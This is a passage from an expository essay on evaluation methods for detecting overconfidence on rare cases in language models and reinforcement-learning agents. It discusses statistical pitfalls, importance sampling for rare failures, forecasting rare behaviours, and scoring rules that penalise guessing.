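Before looking at confidence, the evaluator could define the intermediate stage as the period when accuracy on common cases is within 2 points of its final level and accuracy on rare cases is less than half its final level. If accuracy on rare cases never improves much, as with cases absent from training, no checkpoint will meet this definition, and the claim that overconfidence peaks at this stage will need a different test.

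*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, across six checkpoints, the language model OLMo recalled frequent facts more easily than rare ones from early in pretraining, and that the difference grew over time. An evaluator who saved checkpoints only near the end of pretraining could therefore miss the start of the intermediate stage.

The evaluator uses accuracy on rare questions both to identify the intermediate stage and to calculate the overconfidence gap, so chance can create a false peak in the gap. If a checkpoint happens to do badly on those questions, it is more likely to qualify as intermediate, and its gap will also look too large. To prevent this, the evaluator can use half of the rare questions to identify the stage and the other half to measure the gap.

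Testing only questions on which two checkpoints disagree creates a similar problem. One checkpoint is right and the other wrong on every such question, so accuracy over the pair is always 50%, whatever the model's overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues correct for this selection. If the two checkpoints have confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one's corrected confidence is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

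The correction changes confidences of 90% and 60% to 86% and 14%. It is exact only if the original confidences are calibrated and the two checkpoints' successes are independent given those confidences.

### How many cases are enough

If 1% of cases are rare, a random sample of 40,000 contains about 400 of them. With a true accuracy of $a$ and $n$ cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

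$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 400 cases and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. The overconfidence gap has its own standard error, which is the standard deviation of confidence minus correctness across the cases, divided by $\sqrt n$. The two standard errors are often about the same size.

Picking the largest gap from many checkpoints exaggerates any peak. Suppose the true gap never changes and the evaluator tests 20 checkpoints, each with an independent standard error of 2.5 points. The largest measured gap will be about 4.7 points too high on average. Using the same cases at every checkpoint reduces this problem, because an unusually hard sample affects all checkpoints alike. Comparing stages defined in advance avoids picking the largest gap.

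Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure for small groups because it averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps don't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads 400 answers evenly over ten confidence bins. With only 40 answers per bin, each bin's accuracy will usually differ from its confidence by several points, and ECE will come to about 5 points although the true error is zero. With 40,000 answers, it would be about 0.5 points.

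A rare group can therefore appear worse calibrated than a common one just because it is smaller. The signed gap avoids this problem, since its average error here is zero and its standard error is about 2 points. ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Wang and colleagues used a smoothed version without bins, but smoothing cannot make up for having few cases.

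### Testing rare hazards more often than they occur

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10,000 trials and the learner fails half the time when it does. Failures then occur once in 20,000 trials, and a tester needs about 60,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, or two million trials.

A tester can instead include the hazard in 20% of trials and correct for this afterwards by weighting the results. The weight for each type of trial is its natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$ for hazard trials and $0.9999/0.8$, or about 1.25, for ordinary trials.

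For example, suppose the learner fails 500 of 1,000 hazard trials and 4 of 4,000 ordinary ones. The unweighted failure rate is 10%, but the weighted rate is

$$\frac{500\times0.0005+4\times1.25}{5{,}000}=0.00105,$$

or about 0.1%. The overconfidence gap on the hazard alone doesn't need weights, because all the hazard trials count equally. With 1,000 of them, the standard error of accuracy is at most 1.6 points. Random testing would take ten million trials to produce as many.

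The correction assumes that the learner behaves the same way in the test as outside it. A pilot whose engine fails on every fifth simulated flight will start to expect failures, and an agent that keeps learning during the test may adapt too. The tester can reduce this problem by spreading the hazards over many learners.

### Using weaker agents to find a stronger agent's failures

Testers can test hazards more often only if they know what the hazards are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a way to find hazards from failures earlier in training. They tested reinforcement learning agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a human-like body and failed if the body fell.

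The finished agents failed too rarely to provide much data on failures, but weaker versions from earlier in training had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on records of the weaker versions' attempts to predict the risk of failure from the track or starting pose and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

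| Task | Typical attempts to find a failure at random | With the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

(All figures are medians across five agents.)

For the standing task, random testing would have needed over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the agent fall, more attempts than the agent made in its entire training. A tester who ran fewer would probably have concluded that the agent never fell.

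A search for failures overstates how often they happen, so Uesato and colleagues used weights to estimate the natural rate. If a starting condition $x$ has natural probability $p(x)$ and the tester draws it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% reliability, took 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for standing.

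The savings depend on strong agents failing in similar ways to weaker ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a hazard the agent has never learned to handle. It is less safe if practice on common cases creates a new error, as the rise claim suggests could happen, because earlier agents may not have made that error.

The weights keep the estimate right on average, but a typical test can still underestimate the failure rate. Suppose half of all failures occur in situations that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so the tester draws them only once in 10,000 attempts. About 90% of tests with 1,000 attempts will then miss all of these failures and give an estimate of roughly half the true rate. Running random tests as well would at most double the amount of testing, but would catch the missed failures only if they are reasonably frequent.

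Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different points in its training. Reliability did not improve steadily, and the last version was not a safe choice. Ordinary training seldom includes rare failures, so it does little to keep their rate down. The comparison measured failure rates, not confidence, but the results show why an evaluator needs to test more than one late checkpoint.

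Later work has extended the approach to more complex systems. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adjusts the sampling to the system's current state during each attempt. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a risk predictor on a robot's own results. In its walking and object-handling tasks, it updates the predictor as the robot improves, so the predictor depends less on old failures. The predictor's scores rank situations by risk but are not calibrated probabilities.

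### Rare failures of language models

Some language model failures follow patterns that make them easier to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

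The researchers' method first tests random versions of a problem, notes which names and numbers led to failures, and then tests those more often. It weights the results so that this oversampling doesn't bias the estimated failure rate. In the best case, random testing would have needed 156 times as many answers for the same precision. On one problem, the method measured failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both over 99.9% accurate. It needs some failures to start from, so the researchers left out model-problem pairs where they found too few.

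One study counted a failure only when the model's most common answer over several attempts was wrong. Errors that persist across attempts are more likely to be confident mistakes than occasional slips. But an unusual number in the test may not be rare in the training data, so these failures are not direct evidence about rarity.

A rare answer to a common question is a different problem from a confident wrong answer to a rare question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely words, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random tries. Many of these answers had very low probabilities, so they were not signs of overconfidence.

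Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly would need. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method can also estimate how often a model invents facts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

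Evaluators can also forecast failures that a small test doesn't contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability $p$ that each test question produces some unwanted behaviour, and converts it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest scores tend to rise by a constant amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so the paper fits a straight line to the top ten and extends it to larger numbers of questions.

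Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions have a probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The line predicts a probability of at least 0.2% for the riskiest 0.01% of questions, and at least 1.7% for the riskiest 0.001%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 questions, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. An evaluator could apply the same method to confident wrong answers. But the method depends on future questions resembling those in the test. If the test contains no examples of some rare hazard, the forecast will not show how the model handles it.

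### An experiment on practice with common cases

An invented subject suits the controlled experiment outlined earlier for the rise claim. Suppose researchers invent a family of plants whose red berries are edible, except for a rare kind with a white stripe. They train three copies of a model from the same starting point, then test them on new descriptions of striped berries. The results might look like this:

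| Training | Striped examples | Ordinary examples | Unrelated examples | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 55% | 40% | 15 |
| Extra unrelated practice | 200 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Extra common practice | 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 85% | 43% | 42 |

Extra unrelated practice raises confidence by 8 points here. The same amount of extra practice on common cases raises confidence by another 22 points but accuracy by only another 3, which would support the claim that practice on common cases increases overconfidence.

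The claim would fail if extra common practice gave 85% confidence and 65% accuracy, because the model would have learned something that carries over to striped berries. If both of the longer runs gave 85% confidence and 40% accuracy, the overconfidence would come from the length of training. If common practice left confidence at 63% but lowered accuracy to 30%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow because the model had lost knowledge of the exception, not because it had become more confident.

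The rare examples should appear at the same points in the two longer runs, since a model may do better on examples it was trained on recently. Researchers also have to decide whether extra common practice means new examples or repeats, because variety can matter even when the number of examples is the same. In a small classification experiment by He and colleagues, two training sets had equal numbers of ordinary and exceptional examples but differed in variety. Covering ten kinds of exception instead of one raised accuracy on the other nine from 45% to 77%. The same set covered fewer ordinary cases, and accuracy on those fell from 92% to 71%.

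Testing a second group of rare cases, plants with no berries, would help to explain any effect. The two-weight model predicts confident errors on striped berries, which resemble ordinary ones but need the opposite answer. If confidence also rose on the rare plants without berries, the cause would be broader than a misleading resemblance.

One set of runs isn't enough, because random differences between runs can change the result. Suppose that in five repeats, the gap differs between common and unrelated practice by 12, 15, 19, 24 and 25 points. The average difference is 19, with a standard error of 2.5 and a 95% interval from about 12 to 26. Testing a single pair of models on thousands of extra questions could not replace these repeats.

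*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar design. The experiment trained language models further on facts about people, using 40 sentences for each person, and varied how often each fact appeared. When the facts appeared equally often, the models showed almost no preference between the right person and a competing wrong person. As a fact that pointed to the wrong person appeared more often, the models' preference shifted towards that person, about ten times as strongly in Ministral as in Llama. But more practice on one fact meant less on another, so the design cannot isolate the effect of common practice. The experiment also measured preferences rather than calibration.

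*Rewriting History* (2025) shows how to change the training text around chosen facts and check the effects at intermediate steps. Adding relevant documents usually helped a model learn a fact, but not always, so researchers should measure what each copy has learned instead of inferring it from the number of examples.

Such experiments can be affordable even in pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run by changing 1.8% of the data. A similar run could include dozens of invented subjects, each with the same number of rare examples and a randomly chosen amount of practice on common cases. Because all the subjects would share one run, they would need no unrelated filler to equalize total training. The main risk is that practice in one subject also raises confidence in the others, which would hide part of the effect.

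A fuller version of Atir and Dunning's GPS experiment would continue until participants had mastered the common material and give everyone the same few rare cases.

### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests of language models would hide overconfidence on rare cases even if they included enough such cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero on such tests, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

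They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for 75%, but that doesn't match its formula.)

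The made-up learner at the middle of the three checkpoints, with 97% accuracy on 9,800 common cases and 15% on 200 rare ones, shows the difference:

| Scoring | Common cases | Rare cases, all answered | Rare cases, all declined | Better choice on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers score 0 | 9,506 | 30 | 0 | Answer |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points | 8,624 | −480 | 0 | Decline |

Under ordinary scoring, the learner gains 30 points by answering the rare cases, although it gets 170 of them wrong. With a penalty for wrong answers, it loses 480 points. That loss is still small compared with its score on the common cases, so an evaluator should report the rare cases separately.

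A tester can tell a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold, then repeat the test at several thresholds. This measures the model's confidence without requiring it to state a number. If the threshold is 75%, at least 75% of the model's answers should be right. The model is overconfident about rare questions if it keeps answering the same ones as the threshold rises and keeps getting most of them wrong.

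*I-CALM* provides data for this kind of check. In its main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only with a chance of being right above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got about 64% of those right, so it answered some that it should have declined. This suggests overconfidence if the model was following the announced scoring.

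Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring also causes the problem, because developers train models to do well on tests. They prove that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but this doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from it. They also show that errors on rare facts can arise without overconfidence. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if it is well calibrated.

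### Testing only the finished model

Outside evaluators often have no earlier checkpoints, training data or token probabilities, but they can still test the gap claim. They can use popularity to choose rare questions, match them for difficulty, and ask for a percentage confidence with each answer. They can also repeat questions to see whether the answers agree, and vary the penalty for mistakes. Developers seldom publish such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

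Pretraining checkpoints allow a direct test of whether overconfidence peaks at the intermediate stage. The developers of open models such as Olmo 3 and Marin publish these checkpoints, but a closed model may have developed differently. Comparing a finished closed model with older models from the same company is a weak substitute, because the models may differ in size, data and post-training.

If the developer allows customers to fine-tune the model, an evaluator can create a new intermediate stage by teaching it an invented subject. The evaluator controls how often each case appears and can test the model after every round of training, so all three claims can be tested even if the model's original training is secret. The results may not apply to pretraining, though, because a model that already knows a great deal may learn a new subject differently from one at the start of pretraining.
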